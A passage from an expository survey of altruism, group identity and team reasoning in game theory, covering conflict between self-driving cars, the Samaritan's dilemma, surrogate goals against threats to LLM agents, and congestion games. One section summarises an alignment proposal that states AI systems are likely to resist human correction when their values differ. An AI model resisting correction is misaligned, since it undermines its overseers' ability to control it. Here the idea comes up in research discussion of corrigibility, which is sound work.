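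Geary and Gouk measure the problem by an "area of conflict", the share of combinations of the two cars' weights, each between 0 and 1, for which the cars' plans clash. For cars that maximise own + w × other, the area is 1, the same as with no altruism, because no w below 1 makes a car prefer the other's success to its own. For cars that maximise (1 − a) × own + a × other, the area is 0.5, because their plans clash when both values of a are below one half or both are above it. The two formulas express the same preferences, so the second does better only because its range includes agents that care more about the other than about themselves. Geary and Gouk propose that each car care about the other's utility rather than the other's payoff, which gives an area of 0.386.

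### Caring about another's utility

If two agents each care how satisfied the other is, each one's utility depends on the other's, which depends on the first one's again. Write r₁ and r₂ for the material payoffs, u₁ and u₂ for the utilities, and a₁ and a₂ for the weights:

u₁ = (1 − a₁) × r₁ + a₁ × u₂

u₂ = (1 − a₂) × r₂ + a₂ × u₁

Substituting the second line into the first and collecting the terms in u₁ gives:

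u₁ = [(1 − a₁) × r₁ + a₁ × (1 − a₂) × r₂] / (1 − a₁ × a₂)

When both weights are 1, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Each agent's utility then consists entirely of the other's, so both equations reduce to u₁ = u₂, which is true for any shared value. The material payoffs no longer affect utility, so the agents have no basis for preferring one outcome to another.

Short of that extreme, caring about a partner's utility is a weaker form of altruism than caring about their payoff. The formula gives an altruism weight of w = a₁ × (1 − a₂)/(1 − a₁), which is simply a when both agents have the same a. Two agents with a = 0.5 have w = 1 if they care about each other's payoffs, but w = 0.5 if they care about each other's utilities. The partner's utility depends partly on the agent's own payoff, so an agent that cares about it is partly caring about itself. In the running dilemma, a = 0.4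 is enough for cooperation when agents care about payoffs, but they need a = 2/3 when they care about utilities.

This also explains why the area of conflict is smaller, but it makes the reduction less attractive. Under the new formula, two cars can never both prefer to give way, so in every remaining clash both go ahead. The share of weight combinations that lead to such clashes rises from 0.25 to 0.386. Geary and Gouk simulated 25 combinations and found conflicts in 9, compared with 13 under the simpler formula. According to the formulas, both cars go ahead in all 9 of the new conflicts but in only 4 of the 13 old ones. The simulated cars had collision avoidance, and both kinds of clash received the same penalty, but on a road two cars that both wait are usually safer than two that both go.

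Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, proved a much more optimistic result about agents of this kind. If each agent's utility depends only on its own action and on the others' utilities, then under some conditions every Nash equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would give one agent more utility without giving another less. For example, suppose two friends each decide how much to exercise, and each is happier when the other is happy. Each friend's exercise affects the other only by changing how happy the person exercising is, so the choice that is best for one friend is best for both. The theorem also holds when agents resent each other.

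The main condition is that the equations linking the two agents' utilities have one stable solution, which they may not. If each agent's utility is 1 plus the other's, the equations have no solution. If each agent's utility is the square root of the other's, they may both be at 0 or both at 1, like a couple who could be miserable or happy together. If each agent's utility is its own consumption plus twice the other's utility, there is one solution, but in it both agents are worse off whenever either consumes more. That solution is also unstable, because a small loss to one agent would lower the other's utility by twice as much, which would then lower the first agent's utility even further, and so on without end.

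The Prisoner's Dilemma falls outside the theorem even when the players are fond of each other. When one player defects, the other loses 6 whether or not the defector enjoys it, so the harm comes from the action and not from the defector's utility. Ray and Vohra show that the dilemma can be written in their form, but only with utilities that jump or fail the stability condition. They do not suggest that games of this form are common. The thresholds therefore still matter for most conflicts of interest.

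### Repeated play and threats that altruists would not carry out

In the repeated dilemma of the first section, the threat of permanent defection kept selfish agents cooperating if the chance of another round was at least 4/9. That chance is the discount factor, which weights the next round relative to the present one. For altruists, cooperating is worth 6 + 6w in every round, while defecting is worth 10 once and 1 + w in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if the discount factor is at least (4 − 6w)/(9 − w). A little altruism therefore lowers the requirement, from 0.44 for selfish agents to 0.375 at w = 1/9.

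Above 1/9, an agent that expects its partner to defect prefers to cooperate. Mutual defection is then no longer an equilibrium of the single round, so neither agent has reason to believe the other's threat to keep defecting. Alger and Weibull conclude that between the two thresholds this strategy cannot sustain cooperation, however patient the agents are, so a pair with w = 0.3 would do worse than a selfish pair.

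Alger and Weibull leave other forms of punishment aside, and in this game one of them works. In the middle range the single round has two lopsided equilibria, and the agents can agree that whoever defects first must accept the worse one from then on, cooperating while the other defects. The offender then gets 10 once and 10w in each later round. Cooperation lasts if:

6 + 6w ≥ (1 − δ) × 10 + δ × 10w

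where δ is the discount factor. Solving for δ gives a minimum of (4 − 6w)/(10 − 10w), which is 0.375 at w = 1/9 and falls to zero at w = 2/3. The threat is credible because neither agent would gain by departing from it. An offender with w above 1/9 prefers to cooperate with a defector, and a punisher with w below 2/3 is glad to defect against a cooperator. The agents do have to agree on who offended, which may be hard if either can make mistakes or misread the other's actions.

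The idea that altruism can undermine cooperation in this way goes back to *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (Bernheim and Stark, 1988), which argued that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they are so reluctant to punish. In its example, which Alger and Weibull set out in full, two people each own one unit of a different good and decide how much of it to keep. Each person's material payoff is the fourth root of the product of the amount kept and the amount received. If both give away half, each gets 0.71. A selfish pair keep as much as the rules allow, 99%, and each gets 0.32. A pair with w = 0.1 keep 91%, and each gets 0.54. Altruism makes the breakdown of cooperation much less harmful, and so a weaker deterrent to cheating. It also makes cheating less tempting, but by a smaller amount. The table gives the lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation in each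 case, calculated from the formulas.

| w | Dilemma, threat of mutual defection | Dilemma, threat of the offender's worse equilibrium | Sharing game, threat of keeping more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | not credible | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | not credible | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | not credible | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | not credible | 0.20 | 0.39 |

In the sharing game, altruism does harm only when the agents are patient enough for a selfish pair to cooperate but not for an altruistic pair. With a discount factor of 0.3, a selfish pair can cooperate and get 0.71 each, while a pair with w = 0.1 cannot and get 0.54. With a discount factor of 0.2, this threat cannot sustain cooperation in either pair, and the altruists are better off.

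### The Samaritan's dilemma

People can also exploit an altruist by arranging to need help. Suppose a selfish son decides whether to save or spend, and his mother, who has w = 0.5, then decides whether to help him. Without help, he ends up with 6 if he saves and 2 if he spends. Help costs her 2 and is worth 5 to him if he has spent his money, but only 2 if he has saved it. She therefore helps only if he has spent, because 0.5 × 5 is more than 2 and 0.5 × 2 is less. He foresees this and spends, because 2 + 5 is more than 6. If he had saved, the family's material total would have been 6 and the mother's utility 3. Instead, the total is 5 and her utility is −2 + 0.5 × 7 = 1.5. A selfish mother would never help, so her son would save.

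*The Samaritan's Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2025), an essay from 1975, traced this problem through social policy as well as private charity. The problem can arise even when the recipient is not selfish. The son in the example would still spend if he gave his mother's payoff any weight below 0.5. Alger and Weibull cite earlier work by Lindbeck and Weibull in which people who care about one another save too little for old age because each expects help from the others. All of them would gain if they could commit to not helping. Bernheim and Stark add that an altruist who expects to be exploited may take wasteful steps to prevent it, which also leaves everyone worse off.

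The order of moves matters. If the mother could commit in advance not to help, her son would save and she would get her best outcome. In the economist Gary Becker's rotten kid theorem, by contrast, a selfish child behaves well because an altruistic parent acts last. If the parent will divide the family's income afterwards, the child gains by making that income as large as possible. *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid* (Dijkstra, 2006) gives the conditions for each result. An altruist who moves first can reach her best outcome if, at the margin, the selfish agent's action affects only his own payoff. An altruist who moves last can do so if the selfish agent cannot change how much she must give up to raise his payoff by a given amount. The son in the example does change this, because if he spends, the same 2 units of help raise his payoff by 5 instead of 2.

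### Extortion through those an agent cares about

A third party can exploit concern too. An agent that maximises own + w × other would give up as much as w × h of its own payoff to prevent a harm of h to the other. If w = 0.5, someone who credibly threatens to reduce the other agent's payoff by 10 can demand up to 5. A selfish agent would give up nothing in response to the same threat. Stronger concern increases how much an extortionist can demand, and concern for more agents increases the number of possible victims. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists coercion and extortion among the ways AI agents could come into conflict.

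An agent could commit never to give in to threats, but the victim would still suffer if the threatener went ahead anyway. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests another remedy, which redirects the threat towards something harmless. In the paper's example, an AI agent makes decisions for Bob, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob gives his agent a surrogate goal, which makes it treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as just as bad as the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, and she is as likely to get her way as before. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

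The remedy limits the damage from threats that fail, but it does not stop Alice from making threats or Bob's agent from giving in. It also depends on Alice believing that the agent really has the surrogate goal. Because the agent minds both threats equally, she has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat would give her a reason, but it might also change how the agent behaves towards people who ignore the surrogate goal.

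Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and compared how often language models gave in to the two. Instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked much better, as did a procedure that used a model three times: to detect a threat to burn money, to translate it into the ordinary threat, and to respond to the translation without seeing the original. This procedure also had the fewest side effects, such as a general tendency to prevent money from being burned when nobody was making a threat. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, which was already old by 2026, and every scenario offered only two responses, giving in or refusing.

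## Identifying with a group and caring about its members: the difference

The agents in the previous section cared about other individuals, and each decided alone what to do. People also act for a family, a profession or a country, and may count its successes as their own. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether this is just altruism towards the members or something that cannot be modelled by giving weight to the members' payoffs.

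### Sympathy and commitment

In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) criticised the assumption that people pursue only their own interest, and noted that economists can make it true by definition. If someone chooses x over y, an economist can declare that x gives that person more utility. The egoist, the altruist and the class militant then all appear to maximise their own utility, as long as their choices are consistent.

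*On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* (Peacock, 2019) examines Sen's distinction between two reasons for helping others, sympathy and commitment. Sympathy means that other people's fortunes affect one's own welfare, as when knowing about torture makes one feel sick. People who act on sympathy help because they expect to feel better, so Sen considered such acts egoistic. He first defined commitment as choosing an act that one expects to be worse for oneself than an available alternative. He then widened it to include acts that happen to be best for the person, provided the person would have chosen them even if they were not. If a drug could remove all distress at the thought of torture, someone moved only by sympathy could take the drug instead of giving money to stop the torture, while a committed person would still give.

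In Sen's view, many commitments concern groups between oneself and everyone, such as a class or a community. An altruism weight of 0.5 could describe the choices of either a sympathetic person or a committed one. The distinction between sympathy and commitment is also hard to apply to an artificial agent whose designer has specified a utility but no separate measure of welfare, because no action then counts as going against the agent's own welfare.

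### Payoffs for following a norm

Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, added a person's self-image, I, to the utility function:

U = U(own actions, others' actions, I)

I = I(own actions, others' actions; c, e, P)

Here c is the set of social categories to which the person assigns themselves and others, e is the person's own characteristics, and P is the set of prescriptions for how people in each category should look and behave. People gain by acting as their category prescribes and may lose when someone else violates the prescriptions. Neither effect requires anyone to benefit materially.

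In Akerlof and Kranton's basic example, two people both think of themselves as Greens, and Greens are supposed to do Activity One. Person One enjoys Activity One, but Person Two enjoys only Activity Two. Each gets 10 from doing the activity they enjoy and 0 from doing the other. If Person Two does Activity Two, she loses 2 in self-image, and Person One loses 3 because a fellow Green has broken the rule. He can recover the 3 by retaliating, which lowers his payoff by 1 and hers by 9. He would therefore retaliate, leaving her with 10 − 2 − 9 = −1. She foresees this and does Activity One, so he gets 10 and she gets 0. If he could not retaliate, she would do Activity Two, and he would get 7 and she would get 8.

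Altruism would discourage this punishment. If Person One also gave Person Two's utility a weight of w, retaliating would lower his utility by 1 + 9w and restore 3, which is a net loss when w is above 2/9. In this model, identifying with a group can lead an agent to harm a fellow member whom an altruist would leave alone.

Akerlof and Kranton use the model to explain why men sometimes harass women who take up a "man's job". They surveyed 70 households by telephone about a fictional carpenter who taunts a new female colleague, and 84% thought it at least somewhat likely that he did so because he felt less masculine. This is weak evidence, since the respondents were guessing at a fictional man's motives and just as many thought he was worried that he could no longer joke with his friends. Akerlof and Kranton also argue that subjects in minimal group experiments must have had some prescription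 in mind, because they favoured people with their own label. That does not follow, because subjects who put more weight on in-group members' payoffs would make the same choices.

The blog post *Akerlof and Kranton on identity* (2012) accepts that identity affects behaviour but argues that adding a term to a utility function is too limited a way to explain how it does so. Still, the added term distinguishes following a group's rules from wanting its members to do well.

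### Team reasoning

Sen and Akerlof and Kranton changed what individuals want, but in their accounts each individual still asks "What should I do?" In team reasoning, a theory developed by Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and others, members of a group ask "What should we do?" and then each do their part. The game Hi-Lo shows why this might matter. Two players each choose High or Low without communicating. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing otherwise. If both have an altruism weight of w, the row player's utilities are:

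| | Column player chooses High | Column player chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player chooses High** | 2 + 2w | 0 |
| **Row player chooses Low** | 0 | 1 + w |

Altruism multiplies every entry by 1 + w, so it doesn't change the best responses. High is still the best response to High, and Low to Low, so both choosing Low is an equilibrium however much the players care about each other. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) makes this argument for altruism, and *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) applies it to inequity aversion and reciprocity. The players' payoffs are equal in every cell, so there is no inequality to dislike. When both choose Low, each is being as kind as possible given the other's choice, so neither has unkindness to repay.

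Nearly everyone who plays Hi-Lo chooses High, but this choice doesn't follow from assuming that both players are rational. High is better for a selfish player only if the partner's chance of choosing High is above 1/3, and the partner's choice depends on a similar guess about the player. Gold and Colman argue that treating the partner's two choices as equally likely doesn't solve this. It makes High worth 1 and Low worth 0.5, but the partner could reason the same way and would then choose High for certain, which contradicts the starting assumption.

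Gold and Sugden set out team reasoning as an argument that each member can use:

1. I am a member of group S.
2. Every member of S identifies with S.
3. Every member of S wants U, a measure of the group's success, to be as high as possible.
4. One combination of actions gives a higher U than any other.
5. Therefore, I should do my part in that combination.

Premises 2 to 4 must also be common knowledge, meaning that every member knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. In Hi-Lo, U is the payoff that both players receive. U is highest when both choose High, so each player chooses High. To "identify" with a group here means to think of it as a single agent with a single objective, which is stricter than counting other agents' gains as one's own. Agents with an elastic sense of self weight others' payoffs by distance but choose individually, so by this definition they are altruists.

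Players who share the group's objective may still both defect if they don't use team reasoning. Gold and Sugden give a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 8 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection, and 10 and 0 when one player exploits the other. Suppose both players care only about the average payoff. That average is 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 5 otherwise, so defection is still the best response to defection. Team reasoners would rule out mutual defection. In the dilemma from the first section, by contrast, two altruists with w above 2/3 cooperate whatever they expect each other to do, so team reasoning would not change the outcome.

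The economist Ken Binmore objects to any argument for cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma. He argues that if the payoffs include everything that governs the players' choices, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so anyone who cooperates must be playing a different game. Gold and Sugden accept this for players who see themselves as separate agents. But they reject the assumption that only individuals can be agents, and hold that the payoffs that matter to a person may be different when acting as part of a pair than when acting alone.

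People can choose High without reasoning as a team. In cognitive hierarchy theory, some players pick High because they expect their partner to choose at random, and others pick High because they expect their partner to be one of those players. Gold and Colman object that perfectly rational players would not hold these beliefs, but real people may well hold them. Gold and Colman acknowledge that experiments offer support for both team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory.

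### Why think as "we", and what if the partner does not?

Team reasoning explains what a player who identifies with a group should do, but not why the player should identify with it. Bacharach thought that how people see a situation determines whether they identify with the group, without any choice on their part. Hi-Lo strongly suggests a problem "for us", while the Prisoner's Dilemma may do the same or may bring to mind the danger of a double-cross. Sugden thought that people can choose to reason as a team but that rationality does not require it. The philosopher Susan Hurley went further, arguing that people should ask which unit, individual or group, ought to act.

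Gold and Colman doubt that an argument from self-interest or group interest could answer Hurley's question. This kind of practical reasoning means judging an action by how well it serves some agent's goals. A person deciding whether to act as an individual or as part of a group would first have to choose whose goals to use, and that choice is itself in dispute. A moral theory could supply the goals, but then the case for identifying with a group would rest on morality. Designers of artificial agents face a less serious difficulty, because they already have goals of their own and can choose the form of reasoning that best serves those goals.

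A partner who does not identify with the group raises a more practical problem. In Bacharach's theory, each player identifies with probability ω, and players who don't identify act as selfish individuals. A team reasoner looks for the plan that would give the group the highest expected U if everyone who identifies followed it. In Gold and Sugden's dilemma, with U as the average payoff, a plan to cooperate yields:

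8ω² + 5 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)² = 6 − 2ω + 4ω²

This exceeds the 6 from mutual defection only if ω is above 1/2, so a team reasoner defects when identification is rare. In the dilemma from the first section, however, the total payoff is 10 when one player exploits the other and 2 when both defect. A team reasoner who maximises this total will cooperate even with a partner known to be selfish, and will receive nothing. An altruist with w above 1/9 can be exploited in the same way.

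Bacharach offered this theory to explain why cooperation and defection are both common in one-shot, anonymous Prisoner's Dilemmas. Gold and Sugden put the typical cooperation rate at 40 to 50%. But a mixture of altruists and selfish players could also produce such rates.

Sugden's version protects team reasoners against exploitation because they do their part only if they have reason to believe that the others identify with the group and will do theirs. Cooperation then depends on trust, as it does between inequity-averse agents. In his later work, Sugden counts any convention as a possible team solution if it gives each player more than that player could guarantee alone. Gold and Colman point out that this allows both players to choose Low in Hi-Lo, so the later theory no longer explains why they should choose High.

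### An AI system with no separate interests

*Collective Identity*, a 2023 proposal on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, applies identification to corrigibility, which is an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. It begins with a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his troop. An observer might explain this as altruism towards his comrades. Alternatively, the troop can be seen as the agent, protecting itself by giving up one of its parts. The proposal is to train AI systems that act as parts of a larger whole in this way. Its argument has four premises:

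1. A model that learns to predict data including its own output will form some model of itself.
2. This self-model affects how it behaves.
3. AI systems are likely to resist people when their values differ from those people's values.
4. If a system's self-model covers a human and an AI together, with the AI as an extension of the human, it will have no values of its own to defend.

Such a system would therefore have no reason to resist correction. The proposal contrasts it with chatbots trained to refuse some requests, because every refusal in the training data is evidence that the assistant has preferences of its own. The proposal grants that developers have understandable reasons for wanting refusals. The need for refusals is a serious difficulty for the plan, since a system that merely extended its user's agency would have no reason to refuse to help with a crime.

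A commenter raised a broader version of this problem, which is that people's interests conflict, and giving each person a powerful extension of themselves could make those conflicts far more dangerous. One co-author replied that preventing misuse is a separate problem from stopping AI systems from doing things that the people who deploy them would not want. Another said that they had started with one human and one AI because this seemed easier, but did not know whether the assumption was valid. A system that identified with society instead would still face conflicting interests. As the commenter noted, it would have to balance individuals against families, nations and other overlapping groups, and there is no agreed method for doing so.

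Another commenter pointed out that an ant colony acts as a unit although the ants probably have no model of the colony. Collective behaviour is therefore poor evidence of a collective self-model. The same commenter suggested giving a human and a language model a joint task and rewarding them for the combined result. This reward could teach the model to help its partner, but might not change how the model represents itself.

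It is also unclear how the proposal differs from complete altruism. If the joint system's objective is whatever the human wants, the AI gives the human's interests full weight and its own none. If the objective is something else, such as the joint system's survival, pursuing it could mean sacrificing the human. *Collective Identity* leaves open the formal definition and how to tell identification from altruism, imitation and brainwashing. It reports no experiments.

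### Cases in which the motives lead to different choices

Sacrifice can separate altruists from team reasoners. Suppose a group of five can gain by sacrificing one member, who loses 10 while each of the other four gains 3. An altruist with w = 0.5 will not volunteer, because −10 + 0.5 × 12 = −4, but will sacrifice another member, because 3 + 0.5 × (9 − 10) = 2.5. The sacrifice raises the group's total by 2, so a team reasoner who maximises the total approves of it whoever the victim is. An altruist with w = 1 does too, so volunteering does not prove team reasoning, but being willing to sacrifice others while refusing to volunteer counts against it. If the members are interchangeable, the five possible plans are equally good, so premise 4 fails and the group needs another rule for choosing the victim.

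A group's objective may also differ from the sum of its members' payoffs. An agent that wants its army to win, or its company to survive, might sacrifice some members for a result that leaves the others no better off. An altruist who puts positive weight on every member's payoff would not make that sacrifice.

When one person replaces another in a group, an agent that cares about particular individuals continues to care about the one who left. If its concern depends on membership, that concern shifts to the newcomer. In minimal group experiments, concern almost had to depend on membership, since subjects knew the recipients only by their labels. Akerlof and Kranton's model allows for a third reaction, hostility towards the person who left. They give the example of pupils who taunt classmates for trying to move up in the world, and suggest that people protect their self-image by distancing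 themselves from those who change category. A positive or zero weight on the leaver's payoff would not explain why someone would accept a loss to punish them.

In Hi-Lo, a group's norm can conflict with its members' welfare, as when the group has always chosen Low. An altruist that expects its partner to follow this custom also chooses Low, but it switches to High if it learns that the partner will choose High. An agent that loses more than 2 in self-image by breaking the custom chooses Low even when it knows that its partner will choose High, so both players get nothing. Bacharach's team reasoner chooses High without being told what its partner will do, if it thinks the chance that its partner is also a team reasoner is above 2/3 and expects any other partner to follow the custom. Researchers could give the same choices to language models, which may follow a group's norm without giving any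 weight to its members' payoffs.

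## Theory of many players: traffic, shared costs and networks

In a two-player game, an agent's choice affects only one other agent, but a driver who joins a busy road delays many others a little. Similarly, a customer who leaves a shared service raises the bill for everyone who still uses it. Agents that take these effects into account reduce the total delay or expense in some systems, but in others they can get stuck in arrangements that selfish agents would abandon.

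### Pigou's two roads

In an example named after the economist Arthur Pigou, two roads connect a suburb to a city. The first takes a time equal to x, the share of the traffic that uses it, while the second always takes 1. A selfish driver never does worse on the first road, so everyone takes it and the total travel time is 1. If only a share x took it, the total would be x² + (1 − x), which reaches its minimum of 3/4 at x = 1/2.

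The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost possible. Here it is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. Researchers usually report the highest value found in a whole class of games, such as all road networks with linear delays. (The selfishness level, by contrast, concerns whether the best outcome is stable.)

Altruism needs a careful definition here, because one driver among thousands has almost no effect on the total. Chen and Kempe (2008), in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing*, therefore use the rate at which extra traffic delays everyone else. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, compare this to asking what would happen if everyone acted as one does oneself. If a road takes time d(x), a driver with altruism weight w minimises:

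perceived cost = d(x) + w × x × d′(x)

where d′(x) is the rate at which the travel time rises with traffic. On Pigou's first road this comes to x + wx. Drivers spread out until it equals the 1 they would face on the second road, so x = 1/(1 + w). With w = 0.5, two thirds of them take the first road and the total is 4/9 + 1/3 = 7/9, only 4% above the optimum. With w = 1, they reach the optimum. A toll equal to x × d′(x) would have the same effect on selfish drivers, provided they all traded time against money at the same rate.

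Chen and Kempe proved that the price of anarchy is at most 4/(3 + 2w − w²) for any network with very many small drivers and linear delays. This bound falls from 4/3 for selfish drivers to 1 for full altruists. At w = 0.5 it is 1.07, slightly above the ratio in Pigou's example, because a different pair of roads gives a higher ratio. If the second road takes 1.5 instead of 1, all the drivers stay on the first and the total travel time is 1, although sending a quarter of them to the second would reduce it to 0.94.

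Concern helps even more when delays rise steeply with traffic. The price of anarchy for selfish drivers then has no upper limit, but Chen and Kempe showed that it is at most 1/w if every driver has a weight of at least w. For example, if every driver has w = 0.5, total delay is at most twice the optimum on any network.

### How considerate drivers get stuck

The result changes when there are only a few drivers and each one's choice noticeably affects traffic. In the example below, which doubles the costs in one from Chen and colleagues, three drivers each choose between a short and a long route. Driving on a main road (A, B or C) takes 3 minutes times the number of cars on it, and driving on a side road (a, b or c) takes 2 minutes times the number of cars on it.

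| Driver | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, a | B, C, b |
| 2 | B, b | A, C, c |
| 3 | C, c | A, B, a |

If everyone takes the short route, nobody shares a road, so each trip takes 3 + 2 = 5 minutes and the total is 15 minutes. If everyone takes the long route, each main road carries two cars, so each trip takes 6 + 6 + 2 = 14 minutes and the total is 42 minutes.

Selfish drivers would not stay on the long routes. If driver 1 switches, road A has three cars and road a has two, so the trip takes 9 + 4 = 13 minutes, which saves 1 minute. The short route is quicker for each driver whatever the others do, so three selfish drivers end up with the best total. But when driver 1 switches, driver 3's trip gets 2 minutes longer, while driver 2's is unchanged. A driver with w above 0.5 therefore stays on the long route to spare driver 3. If all three drivers have w above 0.5, they can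 remain in an arrangement that takes 2.8 times as long as necessary. Even full altruists can be stuck there, because the first switch raises the total from 42 to 43 minutes, and the total falls below 42 only after a second driver switches.

Across all games with a finite number of players and linear costs, the price of anarchy is (5 + 4w)/(2 + w) when everyone has the same w, so it rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 3 for full altruists. Chen and colleagues explain that altruists accept more arrangements as stable because they care about the other people a change would affect. The extra stable arrangements can include good ones. The best equilibrium costs at most 2/(1 + w) times the optimum, a limit that falls from 2 to 1 as concern rises. More concern can therefore improve the best equilibrium while making the worst one worse.

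### Shared costs and load balancing

The same problem is more severe when people share a fixed cost. Suppose ten people share a service that costs 20 a year, although another service that costs 1 would serve them just as well. Each pays 2. Anyone who switched alone would pay 1 and save 1, but the other nine would pay 20 between them instead of 18. With w = 0.5, the others' extra 2 counts as 1, which cancels out the saving, so nobody has a reason to switch. Selfish people would leave if the service cost more than 10. Full altruists would never leave one at a time, no matter how much the service cost, because the first switch adds 1 to the total cost.

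The price of anarchy for n people who share costs equally is n/(1 − w), which rises with w. The limit on the best equilibrium again falls as w rises, from 2.93 at w = 0 to 1 at w = 1 for ten people.

In utility games, agents choose facilities, as firms do when they decide where to open branches. The benefit to society depends on all the facilities chosen, with diminishing returns, and each agent earns at least what its own choice adds. Selfish agents in these games always achieve at least half the best possible benefit. Chen and colleagues proved that altruism does not change this guarantee.

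Load balancing is an exception to the pattern for finite numbers of players. Each player has one job and picks one machine, which slows down in proportion to its load. Moving a job affects only two machines. If every job can use every machine, an arrangement is optimal when no single move can improve it. Full altruists therefore cannot get stuck in a suboptimal arrangement the way the three drivers did.

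| Class of games, everyone with weight w | Price of anarchy | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very many drivers, linear delays | 4/(3 + 2w − w²) | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1 |
| Finite number of drivers, linear delays | (5 + 4w)/(2 + w) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Load balancing, linear delays | 4/(3 + w) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Cost sharing among ten people | 10/(1 − w) | 10 | 20 | no limit |
| Utility games | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

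The figures for load balancing assume that players don't randomise. If ten players each pick one of ten identical machines at random, the expected total delay is 19 instead of the optimal 10. This is an equilibrium at every level of altruism, because a player who doesn't know what the others picked has no reason to prefer one machine to another. The exception for full altruists also depends on everyone having the same options. Hoefer and Skopalik (2008), in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, note that full altruists can get stuck in a suboptimal equilibrium when some jobs can run only on certain machines.

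### Are the worst equilibria likely?

The price of anarchy describes the worst equilibrium of the worst game in a class, which real agents may never meet. Milchtaich (2021), in *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games*, notes that this game can differ for each w. A price of anarchy that rises with w therefore doesn't show that more concern would harm any particular group. Milchtaich instead studies how the equilibria of a single game change as everyone's w rises.

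With very many small players, the total cost at equilibrium never goes up. The same holds for a few large players with linear costs if they can divide their traffic between routes. In Milchtaich's example, three players each ship one unit of goods and can split it between a short route and a long one. The total cost falls from 9.69 when they are selfish to the optimum of 9 when w = 1/3, and stays there for higher weights.

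When each player must pick a single route, more concern for others can still create bad equilibria, as it did for the three drivers. But at least one equilibrium never gets worse. These games have a potential, a single number that changes by exactly as much as a driver's perceived cost whenever that driver alone switches route. The arrangement with the lowest potential is always an equilibrium. For altruists, the potential is (1 − w) times the selfish potential plus w times the total cost. Raising w gives the total cost more weight, so the arrangement with the lowest potential cannot become more costly. In the three-driver game, this arrangement has everyone on the short routes.

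Milchtaich's earlier paper, *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012), shows that, in games in general, greater concern for others can lower the players' total payoff only if the equilibria involved are unstable. For example, in a version of rock–paper–scissors with uneven payoffs, each player's expected payoff falls from 0.27 towards 0 as w rises from 0 to 0.25. The equilibrium is unstable, meaning that a small shift in how people play does not correct itself, so they may not stay near it for long.

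This answers part of the objection, since a gradual rise in concern should not make a stable equilibrium worse. The three drivers' bad arrangement is a second equilibrium that appears when w reaches 0.5 and does not develop out of the good one. Above that value, no driver wants to switch routes alone. Drivers already on the short routes will stay there as they become more considerate, but drivers who start on the long routes may need someone to coordinate a joint switch.

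### Altruists among selfish drivers

So far, everyone has had the same altruism weight. When the weights differ, the players may never reach an equilibrium. Hoefer and Skopalik give an example with three selfish jobs, one fully altruistic job and two identical machines, on which each job takes 4, 8, 9 or 11 when one, two, three or four jobs share the machine. With two jobs on each machine, the total is 32. The altruist moves to the other machine because this lowers the total to 3 × 9 + 4 = 31. A selfish job on the crowded machine then moves away to cut its own time from 9 to 8. This leaves two jobs on each machine again, and the cycle repeats forever. This cannot happen with linear delays, for which Hoefer and Skopalik prove that an equilibrium always exists.

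In Pigou's example, if half the drivers are full altruists, they take the second road, the selfish half take the first, and the total delay is the optimal 3/4. The total is 7/9 when everyone has w = 0.5, but the altruists in the mixed population spend twice as long on the road as the selfish drivers. The uniform population has the better worst-case bound. For parallel roads with linear delays that are open to everyone, Chen and colleagues' upper limit on the price of anarchy is 1.07 for the uniform population and 1.14 for the half-altruistic one.

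Altruists can make traffic worse if they cannot use every road. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, studies this problem with self-driving cars in mind, since a planner might program a fleet to be altruistic while human drivers remain selfish. Consider two equal groups of drivers, each making up one unit of traffic, and three parallel roads:

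- Road 1 always takes 2.
- Road 2 takes as long as the amount of traffic on it.
- Road 3 always takes 1, but the first group may not use it.

If everyone is selfish, the first group takes road 2 and the second takes road 3. Every trip takes 1 and the total is 2. If the first group becomes fully altruistic, its members count the delay they cause others on road 2 as well as their own, so they treat it as taking 2, the same as road 1. If they move to road 1, the selfish drivers switch from road 3 to road 2. Road 2 is then as slow as before, and the total is 2 + 1 = 3. The altruists' travel time has doubled and nobody has gained. This is only one of several equilibria, because the altruists are indifferent between roads 1 and 2, but it would be the only one if road 1 took 1.99.

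In networks with linear delays that consist of roads joined end to end or side by side, altruists can raise the total in this way by at most 50%. Brown shows that the worst-case increase, as a fraction of the all-selfish total, equals the share of traffic in the smaller group, so it is largest when half the traffic is altruistic and shrinks to zero as either group disappears. If delays rise with the pth power of traffic, the increase can be p times as large. With p = 4 and an even split, the total can triple.

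Altruists are safe in some networks. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, prove that adding full altruists to selfish traffic never increases the total travel time if three conditions hold:

1. The network consists only of roads joined end to end or side by side.
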